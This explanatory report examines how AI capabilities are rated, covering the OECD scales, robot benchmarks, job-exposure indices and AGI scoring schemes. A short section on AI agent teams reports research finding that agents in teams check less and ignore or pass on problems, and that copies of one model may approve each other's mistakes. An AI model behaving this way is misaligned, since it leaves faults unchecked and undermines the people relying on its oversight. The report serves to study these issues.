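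Google DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes and pipetting liquids. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists results that show both rapid progress and the remaining distance to level 3. Compared with an earlier model, the success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug and placing it on a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Reaching a level requires consistent and reliable performance, and a 52% success rate does not meet that standard.

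The factory robot did one job that its developers had prepared it for. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) instead describes a test of general-purpose language models, which controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and two three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten household and industrial tasks. It kept only the notes and code it had written, then faced ten new scenes per task with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

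Success varied sharply by task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart. These three tasks account for 30 of its 61 successes. All the models could walk the robot to a goal, but together they got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

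The test's changing scenes fit the OECD's emphasis on variety. The conveyor and walking results support level 2 in robotic intelligence and show some of the flexibility of level 3. The dishwasher and laundry results count against level 4 in manipulation, which requires a robot to handle soft objects and moving parts. The simulation leaves out real friction, worn joints and people walking through the room, so it can't confirm a level for physical robots by itself, although the failure to load simulated laundry is discouraging.

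Dedicated robot models may do better at such work. According to 新智元, four leading language models beat specialised ones on RoboColiseum at following instructions and understanding space, but all four trailed a dedicated model at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. One language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the instructions specified holding the handles. A test designed for people would not include this, because nearly every adult knows to hold a pot by its handles.

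These ratings may not last long. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks across five robot benchmarks that the best control program completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. This measure is closer to the OECD's idea of reliability than an average score, which can rise even if performance on every task remains unreliable. On this evidence, level 2 is a safe rating for manipulation and robotic intelligence in late 2026, and level 3 is within reach but not established.

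### Do teams of AI agents belong in this area?

AI systems increasingly work with one another. Developers divide software projects among several agents, which are programs that carry out work over many steps. Robots may soon work together too. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) lists teamwork among the abilities that Google DeepMind is teaching robots. PISA's definition of collaboration would cover this because it refers to agents rather than people. The OECD's social interaction scale fits collaboration between AI systems much less well.

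*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) studied why a team of agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people doing less about a problem because others are present. Agents in teams did less checking, and they ignored problems or passed them on more often. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

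Only experiments can settle whether AI agents behave differently in a group than alone. If they do, testers would have to observe the same agent in both settings, as they would a person. Avrin's 2021 view that testers must consider socio-emotional characteristics in people but not in AI would then need revising.

Even so, much of the OECD's scale would be irrelevant to such a team. Level 3 includes managing simple group dynamics, but most of it concerns body language, personality and emotional exchanges, which agents writing software together may never need. A team could therefore divide its work well and catch every mistake without its members reaching level 3.

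Agents can also cooperate in ways that people can't. A developer can run ten copies of one model, give them the same memory and let them exchange complete records of their work. This may make misunderstandings rarer, but the copies are also likely to share blind spots, so nine may approve a mistake made by the tenth. A scale based on human social interaction covers skills such as reading facial expressions, but not catching an error that all of an agent's collaborators are prone to make.

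It would therefore be better to measure agent teams separately, by scoring the group as Woolley did. Evaluators could give the same tasks to one agent and to a team, and publish both the work completed and the problems missed. Suppose a single agent finishes 70 of 100 tasks and overlooks four serious faults, while a team finishes 80 and overlooks ten. The team is more productive but less safe, and a single level could not show both. The social interaction scale would then measure only how well a system deals with people, which is the use it suits best. Teams of people and agents would need both measures, because an agent that coordinates perfectly with its copies may still leave a human colleague unaware of what they have agreed.

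## Showing non-specialists when an AI limitation has changed

The OECD wrote its levels for people who do not follow AI benchmarks. Its *From PISA to AI* cites a result they would otherwise have to interpret: OpenAI's o1 scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions from many subjects. According to the OECD, hardly anyone outside a small group of specialists understands what such results mean. If a later model scored 0.95, a school inspector could tell that something had improved, but not whether AI could do anything it couldn't do before.

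### What makes a rating readable

The OECD uses five devices to help non-specialists: descriptions in words, example tasks, named limitations, short scenarios and links to jobs. The descriptions show the direction of progress. In vision, a level 3 system can handle modest changes in lighting and a level 4 system large ones. Readers can understand this without knowing how computer vision works, but they may disagree about what counts as large. Example tasks make the difference more concrete. A self-driving car's vision system has to detect vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles, whereas a kitchen robot also has to work out where to grip each object and judge whether the result is good.

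Named limitations are probably the most useful aid to monitoring, because readers can learn from them what to watch for. In its commentary on the ratings, the OECD explains what limited AI in each area. The table gives four of these explanations, each with an invented check that readers can do without any knowledge of AI.

| Area and rating in 2024 | What held AI back | A simple check |
|---|---|---|
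| Language, 3 | Weak reasoning, made-up facts, no learning during use | Correct a mistake and see whether it returns the next day |
| Metacognition, 2 | Trouble judging its own knowledge and using unfamiliar information | Ask for the history of a street that does not exist |
| Vision, 3 | Trouble with large changes in lighting and appearance | Show it the same shelf at noon and at dusk |
| Robotic intelligence, 2 | Unreliable at tasks with several steps and at working with people | Ask it to help put a chair together |

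Passing one of these checks once would prove little. A chatbot might also pass the language check because it saved a note about the correction, even if the underlying model hasn't changed. Still, someone who knows the limitation can ask a supplier about it, which is hard to do with a rating of 2 or 3.

The scenarios are meant to show what a level might mean for society. In the one the OECD has published, AI at level 3, the middle of the problem-solving scale, detects a mosquito-borne disease in scattered data, coordinates dozens of robotic laboratories and proposes a treatment. People direct the response, test ideas on mice, get the vaccine to patients and deal with the ethical questions. The story shows clearly who would do what, but it is a less reliable guide to level 3 because the OECD adapted it from a 2019 research roadmap that predates the scale. The AI also finds the problem by itself,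 while the scale first mentions identifying problems at level 4.

*From PISA to AI* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that AI is most likely to soon affect jobs made up of level 2 and 3 tasks. The OECD expected AI to affect jobs that include summarising information, because this is a level 3 task in knowledge, learning and memory, where AI was at level 3. It expected little effect on jobs that require level 4, such as those in unknown surroundings.

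### One limitation on four scales

Hallucination, the tendency of language models to present invented information as fact, is a good test of these devices because most people who use chatbots have come across it. The OECD acknowledges that its scales treat it differently. The scale for knowledge, learning and memory treats hallucination as solved at level 5. The language scale introduces critical thinking at level 5, but the metacognition scale introduces critical evaluation of one's own knowledge at level 3. The OECD attributes this to experts disagreeing about how hard the problem is, and it may harmonise the scales in a later version.

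Suppose a model can reliably answer 80 of 100 questions and guesses on the other 20. Five guesses are right, so it gives 85 correct answers and 15 invented ones. A later version can reliably answer only the same 80, but it responds "I don't know" to 16 of the others. It guesses on the remaining four and gets one right, so it gives 81 correct answers and 3 invented ones.

A benchmark that counts correct answers would show a decline from 85% to 81%. For a solicitor who uses the model to look up case law, the later version is much better, because the share of false statements among its answers has fallen from 15% to under 4%. The next table shows how the OECD's ratings would probably change if all the leading language models improved in this way.

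| Area | Rating in 2024 | Effect of much less hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Perhaps a rise to 3 |
| Language | 3, only just | None, though the 3 would be more secure |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | None, because level 4 requires learning from experience |
| Problem solving | 2 (language models 1) | None, unless language models overtook the planners at level 2 |

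Even the metacognition rating might not rise. The OECD's short description of level 2 already includes "discerning what they know and what they do not", so a panel could decide that the later model was a good example of level 2. If hallucination, the best-known fault of chatbots, almost disappeared, a reader who followed only the ratings might see one of them rise by one level, or no change. The commentary would change more, since the OECD could no longer give hallucination as a reason for the ratings in language and problem solving.

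The OECD argues that the scales should remind the public that hallucination is one problem among many, which is a good reason not to give hallucination its own scale. But the OECD could easily publish an error rate next to the ratings. It would have to report refusals separately, because a model could avoid every false statement by never answering.

### Re-rating problem solving: an illustration

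The 2024 rating looks most dated in problem solving. The experts rated language models at level 1, below symbolic planners at level 2. The re-rating below is an illustration, not an OECD result. It uses mathematical proofs and a test made up of easy questions, both from late 2026.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly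 poly LP!* (Sophie Huiberts, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI's AI disproved the conjecture that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The last two results have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tests models on 544 questions that are easy for people. Researchers at Google built them from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, on repeated tries and on close variants of a question.

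The table compares this evidence with the OECD's descriptions of the levels.

| Level | Part of the description | Evidence from late 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Problems in precise terms, such as equations and logical constraints | Computer-checked proofs | Yes |
| 2 | Problems in the usual concepts of a field | Proofs of open conjectures | Yes |
| 2 | Predicting how a system will change over time | Indirect: the local smoothing conjecture concerns moving waves | Probably |
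| 3 | Problems in everyday language | 96–98% on a single try, 86% when consistency counts | Depends on the standard of reliability |
| 3 | Social and ethical reasoning | No separate result | Open |
| 4 | Noticing problems in a complex social setting; learning from experience | None, since people supplied the mathematical problems | Open |
| 5 | Unstructured problems that involve several fields and affect one another | None | Open |

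The proofs support a rise only from level 1 to level 2 for language models, however hard the problems were. The first three levels depend largely on how somebody describes a problem. A textbook exercise about waves and a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for 35 years both use the standard concepts of their field, so both count as level 2. This makes some sense because few jobs require new theorems, while many require noticing problems such as an unfair rota. The OECD says that it may extend the scales to abilities beyond the human range, which might allow it to classify results like these separately.

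For everyday problems, the answer depends on how strictly one reads the rule that a system must meet a level "consistently and reliably", because the OECD does not give a percentage. If the threshold were 85%, the five best models would on average pass on both single tries and consistency. If it were 95%, they would pass only on single tries.

Small error rates that add up over repeated attempts could explain the lower figure, without any deeper weakness in the models. A model with a 97% chance of success on each of five independent attempts would get all five right 86% of the time (0.97^5). Real errors are seldom independent, so this is only a comparison. The appropriate measure depends on the use. Someone who asks one question and can check the answer will care about the success rate on a single try. A benefits office that handles thousands of similar cases needs consistency, because two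 applicants in the same position should get the same decision even if they word their letters differently.

A panel would also have to decide which mistakes count as problem-solving mistakes. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and the OECD has a separate scale for vision. If the same share applied to the 14% of cases in which the five best models fell short on consistency, excluding visual mistakes would leave about 4% (0.14 × 0.27), and the models would look reliable at text problems. The exam is also harsher than ordinary use because it started from questions that models had failed. But for a nurse who relies on AI to read a chart, a mistake matters whether it comes from vision or reasoning.

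Reliability has a different meaning for the proofs. The model made progress on only about 9% of the problems it received, but this hardly counts against it, since these were research problems without known answers. How often it presented a wrong proof as a right one is more relevant. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer can check. Such a check makes the model and checker dependable together, even if the model alone sometimes invents a step. No comparable program can check whether an AI has correctly understood a quarrel between colleagues, so reliability in mathematics is weak evidence of reliability in the social parts of levels 3 and 4.

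On this evidence, language models are at level 2 and meet part of level 3. To fully reach level 3, they would need good results on social and ethical problems, which a panel could collect fairly easily. The published rating would still be 2, the level the planners already had, so only the commentary would show the change.

### Where the updates stand

In June 2025 the OECD planned regular updates, the first at the beginning of 2026. Its staff would follow new results on the benchmarks already linked to the scales, look for new benchmarks and turn the evidence into statements about AI's level. Its network of researchers would then check those statements. *From PISA to AI* said the next edition would rate reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1.

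No new ratings appear to have followed, so the latest known ones are those of November 2024. The OECD's project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed no new ratings in June 2026. In September, *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026), a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, still described the indicators as being in beta form. Readers can easily miss the ratings' age because the OECD's report presents them under the heading "Current AI level".

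The OECD also planned a panel of experts who would answer questions about AI every month from 2026, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists. The panel would cover capabilities that no public benchmark tests and notice when researchers began to work on problems that had previously been too hard. As of June 2026, the project page listed no results from the panel.

The benchmark repository is further along. The OECD announced the repository's launch together with the indicators and invited researchers to submit tests of any capability on the scales. The OECD and its experts decide which submissions are suitable for future updates. The repository should make evidence easier to find, but a minister will still need somebody to turn it into a level on the scales.

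### From levels to jobs: the exposure measure

*The OECD AI exposure measure*, published on 26 May 2026, uses the scales to study jobs. It compares AI with the requirements of occupations in all nine areas and combines the differences into an AI Capability Gap index. A low index means that AI is close to what an occupation requires, so the occupation is more exposed. The measure is meant to help with questions about the next 5 to 10 years. Because it uses capability levels, it avoids the main weakness of Tolan and colleagues' scores, which could rise when a research topic became fashionable.

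InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026) reports results for roughly 900 occupations, including these averages for groups of occupations.

| Occupation group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

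Billing clerks, file clerks, bookkeepers and data entry workers scored at or near zero. Chief executives, firefighters, psychiatrists and judges were among the occupations furthest from current AI.

"Current" probably means November 2024 here as well, since the OECD does not seem to have published newer ratings by May 2026. That date also fits a result reported by InvestmentNews, that exposure would spread to computer and mathematical occupations if AI's cognitive capabilities rose by another level. Programming was among the first kinds of work that language models changed, so an index based on the AI of 2026 would presumably have rated it as more exposed.

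A single task shows how levels become a gap. In 2025 the OECD estimated what a teacher needs in order to adapt methods and materials to students' varying needs and interests, which is one of the tasks in O*NET. It arrived at level 5 in language, level 5 in social interaction and level 4 in problem solving, and called these judgements tentative. The simplest calculation subtracts AI's level from the required level in each area, counts zero where AI already meets the requirement, and adds up the results:

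total gap = sum of max(0, required level − AI level)

| Area | Required level | AI in November 2024 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | | 7 |

This calculation is an illustration, and the OECD's formula may differ in its details. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* refers to a "total gap index", which suggests that the OECD also adds the gaps together. Counting a surplus as zero makes sense because a robot's skill at writing doesn't help it hold a cup.

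The total of 7 comes from only three areas, yet it is higher than the 5.8 for educational occupations across all nine. The two figures need not contradict each other, because teachers also do easier work, such as taking the register, and occupations with lower requirements may bring down the group's average. But the comparison shows how much the figures depend on the levels someone assigns to a job. Kalamova, an analyst at the OECD, reports that experts in an earlier study found it very hard to rate AI against job requirements, partly because the categories were ambiguous and the scale was confusing.

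The result also depends on which AI the job is compared with. For language models alone, which were at level 1 in problem solving, the total for the teaching task would be 8, and the illustrative re-rating would reduce it to 7. A school that wants to use one general-purpose system would find it useful to know about this change, but the official figure, which counts the planners, would be 7 both before and after the re-rating.

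### Exposure is not job loss

The OECD presents the index as a measure of potential exposure, not a forecast of job losses. An occupation's future also depends on costs, regulation, how firms reorganise work and what society wants. Readers can easily miss this. InvestmentNews opens its article by reporting that clerical workers face an immediate risk of displacement and gives the OECD's caveat several paragraphs later.

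The same article includes a counterexample from Jeffrey Roach, chief economist at the financial firm LPL. Diagnostic imaging centres were hiring because lower costs had increased demand for scans, although many people had expected the centres to cut staff as AI took over more of the analysis. Demand for bookkeeping, where the capability gap is close to zero, had declined.

Other evidence supports the OECD's caution. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI* surveyed employers and workers in 14 countries in 2026 and found no sign of widespread displacement, although early-career and low-skilled workers seemed to be at greater risk. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared exposure scores with a representative survey of US workers. The scores explained some, but far from all, of the differences between occupations in how many workers used generative AI.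 In most occupations where anyone used it, fewer than half of the workers did.

Workers in equally exposed jobs may also differ in how easily they could find another. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, looked at the 37.1 million US workers in the most exposed quarter of their sample. About 26.5 million of them were in occupations whose workers have an above-average capacity to adapt. The researchers were more concerned about 6.1 million people with high exposure and a low capacity to adapt, who were concentrated in clerical and administrative jobs. These are largely the jobs that score closest to zero on the OECD's index.

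Exposure may even overstate what AI can take over. According to a review of methods for the O*NET system, measures based narrowly on tasks leave out parts of job performance such as adapting to change. For example, a bookkeeper who calms a worried client or covers for a sick colleague does useful work that may not appear in any list of bookkeeping tasks.

### Adding up unequal steps

Even if every rating were accurate and up to date, the index would have another weakness. Adding the gaps treats every step on every scale as equally large, although the levels are only ordered by difficulty. In the total for the teaching task, learning to read body language counts as much as learning to capture humour and tone.

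This can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, a kitchen porter's job requires level 4 in manipulation, two levels above AI, and AI meets all its other requirements. A tax adviser's job requires one level more than AI has reached in each of language, problem solving and metacognition. The porter's total gap is 2 and the adviser's is 3, so the porter looks more exposed.

Suppose researchers work on all three cognitive steps at once, and each takes one year. The two manipulation steps take three years and five years, and the second can't start until the first is complete. AI would then meet the adviser's requirements after one year and the porter's after eight. The sum puts the two jobs in the wrong order because each step adds the same amount to it, regardless of the step's size.

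The OECD's results may contain real cases of this. Food preparation and serving has a gap of 2.5, less than half the gap for legal occupations. But in late 2026 the best language models could hardly put simulated dishes in a rack, though they were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. So the smaller gap is weak evidence that AI will be able to do kitchen work before legal work.

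The OECD could give each step a weight, for example by asking experts how many years it will take, but those weights would be forecasts with large errors. Showing the nine gaps separately would be simpler. *The OECD AI exposure measure* already finds that language and reasoning systems affect some occupations most, while robots and machine vision affect others. With separate gaps, a teacher could read descriptions of what AI still cannot do in each part of the job and notice when one was no longer true.

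## Scoring AI against the CHC model: "A Definition of AGI"

The OECD rates the best AI of any kind in each area, so its nine ratings do not describe any single system. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores one model at a time and adds the results up to a percentage. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's, which corresponds to a score of 100%. Its areas come from the CHC model of human abilities, and its 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who shaped the CHC model.

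A definition with tests lets people check claims about AGI. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test.

### Ten areas, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten areas 10% of the total score. The table shows how many percentage points two OpenAI models earned in each area.

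| Area | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Everything from recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems, planning, working out what others believe | 0 | 7 |
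| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Simple tasks against the clock | 3 | 3 |
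| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The total rose by 30 points. Ten of these came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked, seven from reasoning and six from mathematics. Neither model scored any points for long-term memory storage, or any of the four retrieval points for avoiding hallucination.

These scores are out of date. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, still took its scores from the same table. The latest score from Hendrycks and colleagues therefore appears to be 57% for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

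Results on other tests give some idea of what has changed since. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar environments where it must work out the goal. The score was 99.9% when the surrounding software preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues link this benchmark to adaptation, an ability worth one point that GPT-5 did not earn. If Astra earned that point and nothing else had changed, the total would rise from 57% to 58%. The mathematical proofs of 2026 would add nothing, because GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics.

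### How memory earns its points

Each area splits into narrower abilities, many of which have a close counterpart in the CHC model. Long-term memory storage has nine parts.

| Kind of memory | What the model must remember | Points | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | Links between words, sounds and images | 2 | Naming people from their faces or voices |
| Associative | A user's preferences | 1 | Still using the Oxford comma a week later, without a reminder |
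| Associative | Procedures | 1 | Encrypting a message with a cipher learned two days earlier |
| Meaningful | Stories | 1 | Explaining the plot of a 3,000-word story |
| Meaningful | Films | 1 | Explaining why a character acted as they did |
| Meaningful | Events and their context | 1 | Saying which of two topics came up first |
| Verbatim | Short sequences | 1 | Repeating a phone number or a limerick |
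| Verbatim | Sets | 1 | Recalling at least 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words |
| Verbatim | Designs | 1 | Redrawing a circuit diagram |

The tester must start a new session and switch off outside tools such as web search. In most of the examples, the model must also first process 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences. Otherwise it might look back at the earlier conversation, and the test would measure working memory instead.

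As Hendrycks and colleagues intended, most non-specialists could understand these tests and run several of them at home. Their definition lists tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can replace a test that has become too easy or has leaked into training data. They accept that different people may give the same model different scores, which is a drawback for monitoring. If one person gives a model 60% and another gives its successor 63%, the difference may only reflect a more generous grader.

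Pass marks can also hide large improvements. To earn the four points for avoiding hallucination, a model must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, without searching the web. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, put GPT-5's rate at more than 30%. (Khoja also co-wrote "A Definition of AGI", which has 33 authors.) A successor that cut this rate to 6% would still earn none of the four points, although its users would notice a large difference. A further cut to 4% would earn all four. The full profile, like the OECD's levels, therefore needs to be reported with an error rate.

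### What the score leaves out

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skill because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, this removes six physical or sensory areas of the CHC model, including touch and smell. A robot that learned to load a dishwasher would gain no points for the movements. Excluding physical skill is defensible in a definition of thinking, but it makes the score a poor guide to jobs, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that the score does not directly predict automation.

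Social skills have no area of their own either. Working out what someone else believes is worth two points under reasoning, recognising facial expressions counts towards visual processing, and some empathy questions appear under common sense. None of this tests whether a model can work in a team for a month. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition leaves open whether performing on request is enough. A model might pass every test without ever starting anything by itself.

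The human standard is also higher than "a well-educated adult" suggests. "A Definition of AGI" defines 100% as the score of somebody who has mastered everything tested, rather than somebody with a degree. One of the points for visual processing requires generating a short, natural-looking video, such as a grizzly bear catching a fish, which no adult can do without tools. The paper uses image and video generation as a stand-in for imagination, but this requirement means that a real professor would score below 100%. Giving the tests to a group of graduates would show how far below 100% well-educated adults score.

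### Equal weights are a decision

Factor analysis does not imply that each area should count for 10%. In people, on-the-spot reasoning predicts results on other mental tests particularly well, which might justify giving it more weight. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that this correlation may not hold for AI, and that they weight the areas equally to express "agnosticism" about which abilities matter most. They acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

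Even with equal weights, the score depends on how abilities are divided into areas. Three of the ten areas concern memory, so memory counts three times as much as reasoning. Speed counts as much as reasoning, although Kyllonen thought there was little to learn from testing it in AI. An older version of the CHC model treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If they were combined here and the resulting nine areas were weighted equally, GPT-5 would score 61%. Dropping speed from the original ten instead would give 60%.

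These changes are small, but larger ones are easy to defend. Someone who considers learning from experience essential might give long-term storage 30% and divide the rest equally among the other nine areas, which would put GPT-5 at 44%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes another score based on the CHC model, with half the points for sensory and motor skill. A system that thought perfectly but had no body would score 50%, or 75% if its sight and hearing earned it half of the sensory and motor points.

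### Averages and missing abilities

Any fixed-weight average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) says this treats intelligence as a flat checklist. In his example, a system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for long-term storage gets nine points towards AGI, even though it can't retain anything new.

The geometric mean penalizes low scores more heavily. For ten areas, it is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. Suppose one system scores 50% in every area, and another scores 90% in five areas and 10% in the other five.

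| Invented profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50% in all ten areas | 50% | 50% |
| 90% in five areas, 10% in five | 50% | 30% |

If one of the second system's 10% scores fell to 0% and another rose to 20%, its arithmetic mean would still be 50%, but its geometric mean would be 0%, because a single zero makes the product of the scores zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds an alternative score from a family of averages that includes both of these:

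mean(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the area scores, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores the most of the three, at p = −1. Fourati averages the result over all p from −1 to 1. The uneven system above would score 31.5%, and the even one would still score 50%. GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%. Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is one point higher than the published total.

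Fourati is right that an average can make a model look more general than it is, but his geometric mean is no easier to interpret. GPT-5 scores zero for long-term storage, which should make its geometric mean zero. Fourati reports 16% because he avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends heavily on the number used. With the published area scores, replacing the zero with 1% would give a geometric mean of about 39%, while 0.01% would give about 24%, and no psychological finding favours either choice.

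A strict rule like the geometric mean can also be unfair. A deaf professor who scored zero for hearing and full marks in the other nine areas would have an arithmetic mean of 90% but a geometric mean of 0%, even though she clearly has general intelligence. The problem gets worse when the rule is applied to narrower abilities. When Fourati uses the geometric mean within areas, GPT-5's hearing score drops from 60% to nearly zero, because the model has full marks for transcribing speech but none for rhythm, judging music or telling similar speech sounds apart.

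Fourati supports the 24% figure by noting that it is much closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because the share of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities measure different things. Another test that Fourati lists, a set of hard science questions, would support 58% instead, since GPT-5.1, a slightly later model, scored 88% on it.

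Fourati shows that his formula works without the CHC areas by applying it to 17 ordinary benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro gets 67%. None of the 17 tests whether a model remembers anything from one session to the next, so there was no zero to pull the score down. He warns that no formula can lower a score for a weakness that nobody has tested.

### Workarounds that look like progress

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for strengths that developers use to cover up a weakness. A model with no long-term storage can use its working memory instead, rereading a very long record of earlier work each time. This takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Similarly, a model that makes up facts can use a search tool, which improves its answers but leaves its own recall as unreliable as before.

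Whether such a workaround counts as progress depends on what the user needs. Keeping notes on returning customers may be all the memory an AI shop assistant needs, but an assistant meant to learn a trade from months of corrections may need more. The score is meant to measure the underlying ability, so a model could become far more useful through better note-taking without its score rising.

A low score in one ability can also reflect a weakness in another. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices when shown the figures, but scored 15 to 40 points higher, and better than most people, when given written descriptions of the same puzzles. The models apparently had trouble seeing the puzzle rather than finding the rule. Hendrycks and colleagues test both versions and give two points to each, but they count all four points as reasoning,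 so poor visual perception lowers a model's reasoning score.

### Is 57% more than halfway?

Khoja and Hiscott's subtitle describes AI as already halfway to AGI, which is true of the points, but the missing points are not equally hard to earn. Khoja and Hiscott expect routine engineering to close most of the gaps, including those in vision, hearing and hallucination, but they expect long-term memory storage to need a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models. The last ten points could therefore take longer than the thirty gained between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

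Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's essay, he writes that newer models have made him more confident in this forecast. His threshold avoids much of the trouble with averages, because a model above 95% is missing fewer than five points and so must have more than half the points in every area. A model at 57% could have no points in four areas, since it is missing 43.

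The percentage alone is therefore most ambiguous in the middle of the scale, where GPT-5 scored. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model could reach 90% and still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total. A head teacher choosing a tutoring system would learn very little from GPT-5's total of 57%. From the ten separate scores, she would learn that it could handle the reading and the mathematics but, without some workaround, would not remember what a pupil had struggled with two days earlier.

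## Google DeepMind's ten cognitive faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), which presents Google DeepMind's framework, was published on 16 March 2026. It divides cognition into ten faculties and proposes to report, for each one, the share of adults that an AI system outperforms. The framework has no total score.

The framework builds on Google DeepMind's 2023 paper *Levels of AGI*, which treats intelligence as a matter of degree and rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system at least the 90th, and a "virtuoso" system at least the 99th. Applying these levels to general ability requires deciding which abilities count and testing people on them. The 2026 paper provides a list of abilities and a testing procedure, but not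 the tests themselves.

### Eight building blocks and two combinations

The table condenses the definitions and gives examples from the paper's appendix.

| Faculty | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Extracting and processing information from the senses | Judging depth; understanding speech |
| Generation | Producing outputs | Writing; moving a robot arm; controlling a computer |
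| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring distractions; noticing a sudden change |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Watching somebody do a task; learning from rewards |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Knowing facts; remembering to buy milk at the shop |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deduction; finding the likeliest explanation |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Noticing an error; judging how sure to be |
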